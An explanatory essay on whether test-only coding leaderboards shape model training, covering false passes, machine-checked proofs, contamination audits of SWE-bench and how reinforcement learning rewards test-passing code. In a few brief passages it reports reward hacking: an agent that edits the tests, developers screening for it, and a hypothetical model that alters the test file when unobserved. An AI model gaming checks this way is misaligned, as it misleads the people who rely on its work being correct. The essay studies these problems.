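# Coding Benchmarks as Training Targets and the Risk of Learning Only to Pass Tests

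## Tests, proofs and the claim about coding leaderboards

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic grader. AI developers run their models on the tasks and report the share each model solves. Some tasks require writing a single short function. Others require fixing a bug in a copy of a real software project or completing a job from the command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. When the model stops, the benchmark's software runs the tests on the final state of the environment.

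Coding benchmark scores matter commercially, and they become evaluation targets when developers try to raise them. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 with a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real tasks from public code repositories (The Decoder, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*). OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE (InfoQ, 2026). *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies use these scores to decide which tools to buy.

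Coding benchmarks reward a program for passing tests and almost never require a proof that it is correct. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training towards these scores could hold models back, making them very good at writing code that passes tests but leaving them poor at showing that it is correct.

### How a benchmark decides that a program is correct

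A benchmark's oracle is the method used to determine whether a submitted program counts as correct. It is usually a test suite, which is a list of inputs, each with the output or behaviour that a correct program should produce. *TestJack* (2026), a study of errors in benchmark grading, reports that nearly all benchmarks count a submission as correct if it passes a test suite fixed at the benchmark's release. A test-only leaderboard is a public ranking of models that uses such tests as its only measure of correct code.

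*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a test suite can err. It may reject a good program, for instance because a test looks for one exact error message, or it may accept a wrong program because no test covers the case where the program fails. The argument for proofs starts from the second error, which is called a false pass.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model submits this:

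```python
def largest(xs):
    m = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The program starts a running maximum, `m`, at 0 and updates it whenever it finds a larger number. Suppose the test suite contains only two lists, [1, 5, 2] and [7]. The program correctly returns 5 and 7, so the benchmark records the task as solved. But on [-3, -1] neither number exceeds 0, so the program returns 0 instead of -1.

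The starting value is wrong, but this affects the result only when every number in the list is negative. The program would pass ten thousand tests on lists of prices or ages, just as it passed the two tests, but it would fail a single test on a list of only negative numbers. Whether somebody thought of that case therefore matters more here than the number of tests.

Working software can have the same kind of bug. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that should generate the derangements of a sequence, meaning the rearrangements in which no position keeps its original value. Amrollahi and colleagues describe how an older version compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original one. The function therefore worked when the input was already sorted, but given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] itself, in which nothing has moved. The faulty code passed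 the project's test suite.

### What a proof would have to show

"Return the largest number" is too loose a statement to prove anything about. A formal specification replaces it with a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do on every permitted input. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, break a specification into a signature (the function's name and the types of its input and output) and the conditions that the function must satisfy. A precondition says which inputs are permitted, here the non-empty lists. A postcondition says what must hold of the result *r*:

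- *r* is in the list;
- no element of the list exceeds *r*.

No one can prove that the program above meets this specification. A proof would have to cover every non-empty list, and for [-3, -1] the program returns a value that is not in the list.

The usual way to prove something about a loop is to find an invariant, a property that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. The natural invariant here is that `m` is an element of the list and at least as large as everything read so far. If `m` starts at 0, the first half can be false before the loop has read any numbers. A weaker invariant, that `m` is either 0 or an element of the list, does hold, but the required conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the second line instead sets `m` to the first element of the list, the original invariant holds at the start. Each pass either leaves `m` alone or replaces it with a list element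 larger than everything before it, so the invariant still holds at the end, where it implies both halves of the postcondition.

Running the faulty program on [-3, -1] proves that it violates the specification, because it returns 0, which is not in the list. A search for proofs can therefore end in a proof of correctness, a counterexample, or neither. Finding neither is weak evidence of a bug. As Amrollahi and colleagues grant, a correct program can go unproved because the search stopped too early or because no proof exists in the logic and libraries used.

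A proof can also miss a fault if the specification is incomplete. The faulty program satisfies the second condition on every list, since the running maximum never falls below any number it has read. If the specification contained only that condition, there would be a valid proof that the program meets it, even though the program returns 0 on [-3, -1].

When an author writes such an argument in a formal language, so that software can verify each step, the result is a machine-checked proof. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which the author builds a proof with commands called tactics, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the result. Dafny is a programming language in which the author writes the conditions beside the code and an automatic solver tries to establish that the code meets them. Verus brings the same approach to programs in the language Rust. In Lean,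 the statement to prove about the largest-number program would look like this:

```lean
theorem largest_correct (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    largest xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ largest xs
```

The symbols express the conditions above: for any non-empty list `xs` of integers, the result is in `xs`, and every `x` in `xs` is at most the result. People write such proofs for only a tiny fraction of software because, as Bursuc and colleagues note, verification takes far more human labour than programming. This has led to interest in proof generation, a model's ability to write machine-checked proofs about its own code or code it is given.

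Developers can use tests and proof checkers to train a model as well as grade it. In reinforcement learning from automatically checked rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores each one without a person having to read it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A training environment combines a task with runnable code and an automatic grader, much like a benchmark task. The faulty program would earn the full reward if the grader ran only the two tests above. It would earn nothing from a proof checker with the full specification, but a correct program would also earn nothing if the model could not prove it correct.

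### The claim and its four premises

Amrollahi and colleagues make two arguments, and either could hold without the other. One is about measurement: no finite suite can guarantee that a program is correct, so benchmarks should include tasks that require proofs. Most of their paper supports this, with mathematical arguments, case studies of bugs like the one in SymPy, and an experiment in which two models could neither prove nor refute many of their own test-passing programs. The other argument is about training. They put it conditionally in the abstract: if benchmark targets shape training, test-only leaderboards "risk reinforcing code generation without corresponding proof-generation capability". They don't train a model with proof rewards and another without and compare the two, so the training argument has to stand on its premises. Laid out in full, it needs four:

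1. Benchmark targets shape training.
2. The prominent coding leaderboards score tests only.
3. Training for tests does not build proof generation.
4. Nothing else in training builds it.

Together these imply that successive models will get better at passing tests without getting better at proofs.

The premise that targets shape training is the easiest to believe and the vaguest. Developers clearly have a motive to raise the scores they advertise. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of repository bugs, in August 2024. According to the company's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), it became a standard metric in releases of leading models before OpenAI dropped it over flawed tests and contamination (the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data). There is also a practical link between benchmarks and training. Communications of the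 ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* refers to the "dual purpose of evals" and asks whether curators can package them so that developers can also run them at training time. This evidence doesn't show how much any particular score influences a model's training.

The statement that leaderboards score tests only needs more correction. Amrollahi and colleagues list SWE-Bench Verified, LiveCodeBench (competition problems), Terminal-Bench and Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages), and they are right that all four check finitely many outputs or completed tasks. DeepSWE, with 113 problems in five programming languages, also relies on tests that people wrote, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains. By November 2026, however, at least one prominent ranking had moved beyond tests. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an equal-weight average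 of three benchmarks:

| Component | Tasks | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Tests plus a rubric, with a language model as judge |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Test suite |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Rubric for written answers, with a language model as judge |

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Lu and colleagues therefore check a submission's scope and style as well as its behaviour, and run the model's own tests against the original, broken code to make sure they fail there. This standard is broader than passing tests, but it does not establish that a program is right on every input. A reviewer who reads the largest-number program, for example, might miss the bad starting value.

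Coding benchmarks do include a few proofs. The files that agents submit for Terminal-Bench 3.0 include some in Lean and in Coq, another proof assistant, and the task list in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) includes `lean-midpoint-proof`, `takens-embedding-lean` and `coq-block-bound`. Two of those names also appear among the 66 tasks of version 4.1. If both tasks require proofs, they make up about 3% of that benchmark and about 1% of the whole index, though the Takens task, judging by its name, concerns a mathematical theorem rather than a program. It would be more accurate to say that almost none of a model's standing on the prominent coding leaderboards depends on proving programs correct, and that premise is enough for the argument.

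Training a model to pass tests does not directly reward the ability to generate proofs. A model that submits the corrected largest-number program gets the same score whether or not it could have produced the invariant. The training could still improve proof generation somewhat through transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a model was not trained on. Writing a Lean proof is largely programming, and revising a proof after an error message is much like debugging. Only experiments can show how much proof generation improves.

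The premise that nothing else builds proof generation is the easiest of the four to challenge. Amrollahi and colleagues write that without a proof-based target the ability "has no obvious training signal", but a developer might find one outside coding leaderboards. Lean has a public leaderboard of hard formalization problems in mathematics, on which the top system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264. A developer who trains for results of that kind is training a model to write machine-checked proofs, whatever coding leaderboards reward. Bursuc and colleagues also gave an early reason to doubt the argument in 2025, when they found that off-the-shelf models' success at verifying programs in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. If ability grows like that, either training for tests or something else in training builds it. The rise alone doesn't show which, and Dafny's solver does part of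 the proving.

Amrollahi and colleagues propose adding tasks that demand proofs, and rewarding models during training for proofs that Lean accepts, so that proof generation "keeps pace with code generation". Proof scores could rise without meeting that goal if code generation improved faster. The researchers do not claim that every software task can or should have a full proof today, that proofs eliminate errors in specifications, or that anyone should abandon tests. They also accept that most of the programs their models failed to prove were probably correct.

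### Three meanings of narrowing

Amrollahi and colleagues mostly use "narrowing" to describe the window of time in which developers can still train code and proofs together. The claim that test-only leaderboards narrow what models learn could mean at least three things.

A model trained to pass tests might learn to write incorrect code that passes them. All correct programs pass a test suite, but so do some incorrect ones, and both get the same reward. In the extreme case, called reward hacking, the model stops doing the task and exploits the grader. Artificial Analysis gives the example of an agent that edits the tests. Researchers could check whether training has this effect by using new tests or careful review to find incorrect programs that passed, then measuring whether they become more common as training continues.

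A model might instead learn skills specific to one benchmark's kind of task. For example, a model drilled on fixing small bugs in Python repositories might become superb at that but gain little at designing a new program. Counting false passes would not reveal this problem, because the model's code could be entirely correct. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (August 2026) argues that researchers who rely on a few benchmarks cannot tell genuine ability from optimization for those benchmarks, and recommends explicit tests of transfer between kinds of task.

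Another possibility is that a model never learns to produce proofs, which is the outcome the four premises are about. Such a model could still write the corrected largest-number program every time and handle every other kind of programming task equally well, yet be unable to write an acceptable line of Lean. A different model might prove theorems fluently but edit the test file when nobody is checking. The evidence for each kind of narrowing has to be judged separately, because a finding about one may not apply to the others. For example, even a long list of models cheating on tests is not evidence of whether they can prove a program correct.

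Training on tests could make a model worse at proofs or just fail to make it better. Amrollahi and colleagues assert only the second. To show a loss, researchers would have to measure the same model's proofs before and after training on tests and find that they got worse. Failure to gain would appear as a proof score that stays low while the test score climbs. Developers would have to change or reduce training on tests if it destroyed proof ability, but if it only leaves that ability undeveloped, they can keep the tests and add proofs.

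## How benchmark tasks and scores enter model training

A benchmark can influence training even if developers don't train on its tasks. They can copy its format to make new tasks, train a model on the same type of question, or use its scores to decide which data to keep. Its answers can also accidentally enter the training data. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, describe some of these practices in technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their leading models, so claims about those models rest largely on outside tests and inferences.

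### From a merged code change to a training task

Copying a benchmark's format is the best-documented practice. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes. A user describes a problem in an issue, and a programmer proposes a fix, often with new tests, in a pull request that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. A merged pull request can therefore supply everything a benchmark task or a training environment needs: a problem description, the code before the fix, a solution, and tests to check other solutions.

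One SWE-bench Verified task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its login code queried the database for a user even when the caller supplied no username. The fix added two lines that make the function return early:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe a pipeline that turns changes of this kind into training environments:

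1. The pipeline searches public GitHub records for merged pull requests that resolve an issue, come from a project with a permissive licence, and add or change tests.
2. It splits each change by file name. Test files go into a test patch and everything else into a solution patch. For the Django change, the solution patch would be the two lines above.
3. A language-model agent works out how to install the project and run its tests. The pipeline saves the working setup as a container image, a snapshot of the software and everything it needs to run.
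4. The pipeline adds the test patch to the old code and runs the project's whole test suite, then adds the solution patch and runs the suite again. It keeps the task only if at least one test flips from fail to pass. A test that looks for unnecessary database queries, for example, would fail on the old Django code and pass on the new.
5. It reruns each task three times and drops those whose results vary.
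6. Three language models judge whether the issue is clear enough to implement. The task survives only if all three agree that it is.

In training, the model receives the issue and the old code, but not the fix or the tests. It earns the reward if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before.

Researchers built SWE-bench to measure models, and others soon adapted its method to train them. SWE-Gym was one of the first open collections of training tasks. SWE-smith creates its own bugs by altering working code until tests fail. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of both collections.

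| Collection | Tasks | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (2024, for evaluation) | 500 | Merged fixes in Python projects |
| SWE-Gym (2025, for training) | 2,438 | Real repositories |
| SWE-smith (2025, for training) | 50,000 | Faults planted in 128 repositories |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026, for training) | 32,079 with ready-made containers, and over 120,000 with installation instructions | Merged changes |

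Badertdinov and colleagues narrowed about 580,000 candidates to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. For the larger set, they dropped the requirement of a linked issue and had a language model write each problem statement from the pull request's description and the fix, so the statement is based partly on the task's answer.

Badertdinov and colleagues used SWE-bench's format, and they based their clarity check on the rubric that human annotators had used for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's criteria for a well-posed task therefore help decide which tasks a model trains on.

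Building tasks this way leaves out any fault that the tests cannot detect. Han and colleagues deliberately planted bugs only in functions that a project's tests exercise. Across 25 repositories, the share of planted bugs that became usable tasks rose from 35.0% to 50.7%. The rule that a test must go from failing to passing has a similar effect on real changes. A correction to the starting value in the largest-number program would qualify as a task only if its author had also added a list of negative numbers to the tests.

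Two developers describe using such environments to train large models. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes over 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages. The eight benchmarks in the report's opening chart include SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection gathered several million automatically checkable tasks across all subjects for its open-weight model Beam and kept nearly one million. Its software engineering candidates came from its own pipeline, from vendors, and from seven open collections that include SWE-gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench V2. Reflection found the open collections most valuable early on, but they needed heavy filtering for quality and difficulty at full scale. Reflection also had to screen its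 tasks for reward hacking. Both developers also generate command-line tasks in the Harbor format, which Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses.

These accounts show that developers train on tasks in SWE-bench's format, but not that they do so because of the leaderboard. Public repositories contain a huge number of tests, and tests easily provide an automatic reward, so developers might have built the same environments without any leaderboard. Reflection's mathematics tasks suggest that easy checking matters. Reflection kept only questions with a numeric or symbolic answer that software could compare with the model's, which rules out any question that asks for a proof.

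The remedy that Amrollahi and colleagues propose relies on formal specifications and proofs. Programmers rarely write these, so a pipeline cannot collect them from merged changes as it collects tests. Even if a leaderboard required proofs, someone would still have to write or generate the specifications.

### Answers that leak into training data

SWE-bench's tasks come from public repositories, so their answers are public as well. A model can learn the two-line Django fix from a later copy of Django's source code, even if the model's developer has never downloaded the benchmark.

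OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found such leaks. The first signs appeared when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

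OpenAI then built an automated probe and ran it for every task in SWE-bench Verified. The probe gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw the same details out of another model. The target models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information had appeared. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and might have revealed them to the target, a second judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the cases they published.

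All three models reproduced details of a task or its fix. GPT-5.2 received the Django task's identifier and a fragment of its description, and returned the exact condition used in the fix. Gemini received only the identifier of a different Django task, and returned details of the description word for word, along with the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Claude named the file and function involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the code beneath it.

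The evidence is weaker for Claude than for Gemini. The Astropy fix only deleted code, and Claude quoted the deleted passage. Claude could have learned that passage from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the fix, and the prompt had already mentioned what the change was meant to stop. Gemini's answer included text that the fix had introduced, which is much harder to explain without exposure to the fix or to later versions of the code.

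OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model had memorised. The audit therefore shows that answers reached the models from all three companies, but it doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, and its review of the benchmark's tests suggests why.

The company picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

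- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of implementation that the description left open. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One SymPy task described a single issue, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A model that has seen the fix knows the name missing from the task description, while a model working only from the description has to guess it. On such tasks, memorising the answer can help more than programming skill. The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them, and not the share across the whole benchmark. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside this selection. Scores near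 the top had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With so little room left for improvement, flawed tasks could account for much of the difference between leading models.

Developers try to keep benchmark answers out by searching their training data for matching text. For Beam's main body of training text, Reflection removed any document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in an evaluation item, a token being a word or piece of a word. For the tasks used in reinforcement learning it compared sets of seven-character sequences. If *A* and *B* are the sets for two texts, their similarity is

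J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Reflection treated a similarity of 0.80 to an evaluation item as contamination. It acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that this method can miss paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside long documents. Someone could rewrite the largest-number program with new variable names and a different kind of loop, for example, and few of the seven-character sequences would match.

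Checks for similar meaning can catch some of these cases. Reflection used them on its competitive-programming data, asking whether a training solution would solve a benchmark task after only mechanical changes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking all 1,535 training tasks in its collection against 3,251 evaluation items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

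Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the text filters miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently. The web version of their study, *soft contamination*, reports at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. These duplicates can arise without copying. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written for their own purposes.

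The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the MBPP problems. Before this training it solved 46.4%. Exact copies raised its score to 63.0% on the copied half but only to 48.8% on the other half, much as memorisation would predict. Reworded copies raised it to 55.1% on the copied half and 53.6% on the other. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the seven-point gain on unseen problems is only suggestive. The effect was clearer on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, where training on reworded copies of half the problems raised the score on the other half from 66% to about 86%. Deleting every leaked answer would not remove this kind of gain, because the model gets better at problems whose answers it has never seen.

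### Practice without the answers

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as using knowledge of what an evaluation asks for during training, without using its test items. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to a model's early training because the main benchmarks use that format. The researchers don't regard this as malpractice, but they argue that it distorts comparisons, since one model may outscore another only because it has had more of this training.

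They tested the idea on 56 models and two benchmarks that dominated comparisons from 2022 to 2024: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level mathematics problems. To separate practice from size, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in its main training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ measures how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

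The researchers then trained all the models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models had improved a lot from this training and newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones may already have trained on similar material.

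Two further experiments support that explanation. When the researchers trained only copies of the older models on the practice material, those copies gained leads of similar size, and training all the models further erased the leads. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when scored by the probability they assigned to each possible answer. Once the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the newer models led because they were better at that format. Memorised answers could hardly explain the change, since the questions were the same in both formats.

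The correction, now known as train-before-test, is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the practice and 88% after.

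Suitable practice material does not always exist, and the choice of material can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, instead used reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. Their method teaches the format with one labelled example, then rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, so the model never sees the benchmark's other answers. On mathematics problems, specially trained versions of one model had led the original by 27 points on average, and this practice nearly closed the gap. Some differences remained, including the advantage of a version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

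None of these experiments included coding benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues used models far smaller than the current leaders. Extending the results to SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one because developers' training environments closely resemble those benchmarks. An outside researcher could test it by giving several open-weight models equal practice on SWE-rebench V2 and comparing them. Closed models would be harder to include, because outsiders can train them only as far as the developer permits.

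A score that depends on practice can still be useful to someone choosing a coding assistant, who wants to know how well it works today. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is the right way to find out. The correction matters more for judging what a model could learn. By the same reasoning, a low score on a Lean benchmark might mean that a model has had little practice at writing proofs, and a modest amount of training could then raise the score quickly. In that case, leaderboards that ignore proofs would be delaying an ability that developers could add later with little training.

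### Choosing data and results by score

Benchmarks can also influence training when a developer uses them only to compare options. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers openly used benchmarks to select pretraining data. They scored documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a fast classifier to predict those scores for a much larger collection, and by default kept only the top 10% of the text. A document can be selected because it resembles the benchmark's material, even if it contains no benchmark questions.

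A more common method is to train small models on different data mixtures and see which does best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that Google and Meta used extensive benchmark comparisons to set the mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3, and they count this as implicit training on the test task. For one stage of Beam's training, Reflection ran small trials of each new data source, taking half the data from that source and half from an established mixture. When it extended the length of text that Beam could handle, it found that some mixtures raised scores on long-text benchmarks such as RULER while lowering others. It chose the proportions by searching systematically for a good balance.

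This kind of selection transfers information from the benchmark to the model, and some of that information is noise. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good mixtures, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The winner will score about 1.9 points above average by luck alone.

For proofs, the greater concern is that developers may not measure them. Training on Lean files might not improve a model's SWE-bench score. A developer that judges data only by test-based coding scores would then have no reason to keep those files and some reason to replace them with more Python. Leaderboards could therefore hold back proof generation without anyone deciding against it. No developer has documented such a case, and one that also measures performance on mathematical proofs would have a reason to keep the files.

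Developers can make similar choices during training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Reflection scored Beam's checkpoints on a fixed set of benchmarks whose tasks it had excluded from reinforcement learning. Beam scored 35% on DeepSWE when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. Between those two checkpoints, Reflection added a harder set of software tasks to the training. It changed the mixture of tasks five times during the run. Reflection documents both the scores and the changes, but the idea that the scores guided the changes is an inference.

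After training, the developer chooses which results to announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific measurement.

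None of the three benchmarks that they name as widely used requires a proof about code. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions, LiveCodeBench runs tests on code, and AIME 2025 asks for whole-number answers to mathematics problems. GLM-5's opening chart doesn't include a benchmark devoted to such proofs either. Such a benchmark could still be among the roughly 146 that only one developer highlighted, but developers would not be competing on it.

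The fragmentation also weakens a simple version of the argument that benchmarks serve as training targets. If most benchmarks are highlighted by only one developer each, the industry is not optimising for a single list. A developer can also pick results that flatter a finished model, in which case the choice of benchmark depends on how the model scored. The argument is strongest for the few coding benchmarks that recur from release to release.

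Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, describes a more deliberate process in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, where he writes that "training on the test set is a new art form." He points out that benchmarks are almost by definition tasks that can be checked automatically, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning. According to Karpathy, teams inside AI labs inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks, and models become strong in those areas while remaining weak elsewhere.

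Karpathy knows the industry well, but he names no lab and gives no example. His account fits what Zhipu and Reflection have published about their own environments. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, his account remains informed testimony. The leaks OpenAI found are direct evidence that those companies' models were exposed to answers, but such exposure can happen without any plan to raise a score.

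### Eight months of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% matches the score that Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5.

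The same audit led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After software agents examined each one in detail, a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced engineers also reviewed every flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. In one task, the description showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

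A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers'. It might have guessed what the tests required, memorized the original fix, or submitted incomplete work that the tests failed to catch. The published scores don't show which of these happened.

It is also unclear how much of the 57-point rise came from better programming and how much from practice on similar tasks. Memorised fixes probably explain little of it, because OpenAI had found few leaks, although it checked only models available in February. Practice is a plausible cause because the benchmark and the training pipelines both draw on repository histories. Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, the score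 on the remaining tasks would still have roughly doubled.

The engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks also found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incorrect solutions can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), more than twice the share the agents had identified.

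## What a test-based reward selects for

How much false passes like those in SWE-bench Pro harm a model in training depends on more than their number.

### How often a wrong program passes

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on a share ε of inputs, and a tester draws k inputs at random, each independently of the others. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that the program passes all of them is

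P = (1 − ε)^k.

Amrollahi and colleagues calculate the chance that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass every test. With 1,000 tests, the chance is about 90.5%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 30,000 tests.

The value of ε depends on both the program and where the inputs come from. The faulty largest-number program fails only when every number in the list is negative. If the tester draws lists of five numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the program fails on one list in 32 and has a 4% chance of passing 100 tests. With lists of twenty numbers, it fails about once in a million and would almost certainly pass 1,000 tests. If the inputs are lists of positive prices, ε is zero.

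Programmers usually choose their tests instead of drawing them at random. A well-chosen test, such as a list of only negative numbers, has the same effect as raising ε, but only for the kinds of bug that somebody thought of. In an example from Amrollahi and colleagues, binary search in Java's standard library found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends, and the sum overflowed when the array was large enough. The bug survived for nearly a decade because no test used an array that large.

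The formula doesn't apply to tests that were chosen rather than drawn at random, or to tests that resemble each other, since testing a program on ten lists of prices reveals little more than testing it on one. It also doesn't cover faults that depend on timing, such as two processes changing the same data at once. And it holds only if the program was fixed before anyone drew the tests. But in training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that pass. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 wrong attempts will pass.

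### What training does with a false pass

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task: 70 are correct, 5 are wrong but pass the tests, and 25 fail. A developer who keeps only the programs that pass has 75, including the 5 wrong ones. The share of wrong programs has dropped from 30% to 6.7%, so even an imperfect test suite can remove most of the wrong programs. If the model then learns to reproduce those 75 programs in the same proportions, one in 15 of its programs will still be wrong, but the same tests can't improve it any further because everything it writes will pass.

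Reinforcement learning treats the two kinds of passing program equally too. The usual algorithm for open reasoning models is GRPO, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average here is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. All 75 passing programs get an advantage of about +0.58, whether or not they are correct, and the 25 failures get about −1.73.

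Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this process as natural selection among kinds of solution. The outcome depends on

J = (share of correct programs that pass) − (share of wrong programs that pass).

In the example, J is 70/70 − 5/30, or about 0.83. The theory predicts that wrong solutions die out whenever J is above zero and that grading errors only slow this down. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted change at J = 0 when they added random errors to the grading of Python tasks.

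The prediction assumes that the grader's errors are random, so a wrong program that passes once may fail the next time. With a fixed test suite, the errors are the same every time, so if the faulty largest-number program passes once, it always passes.

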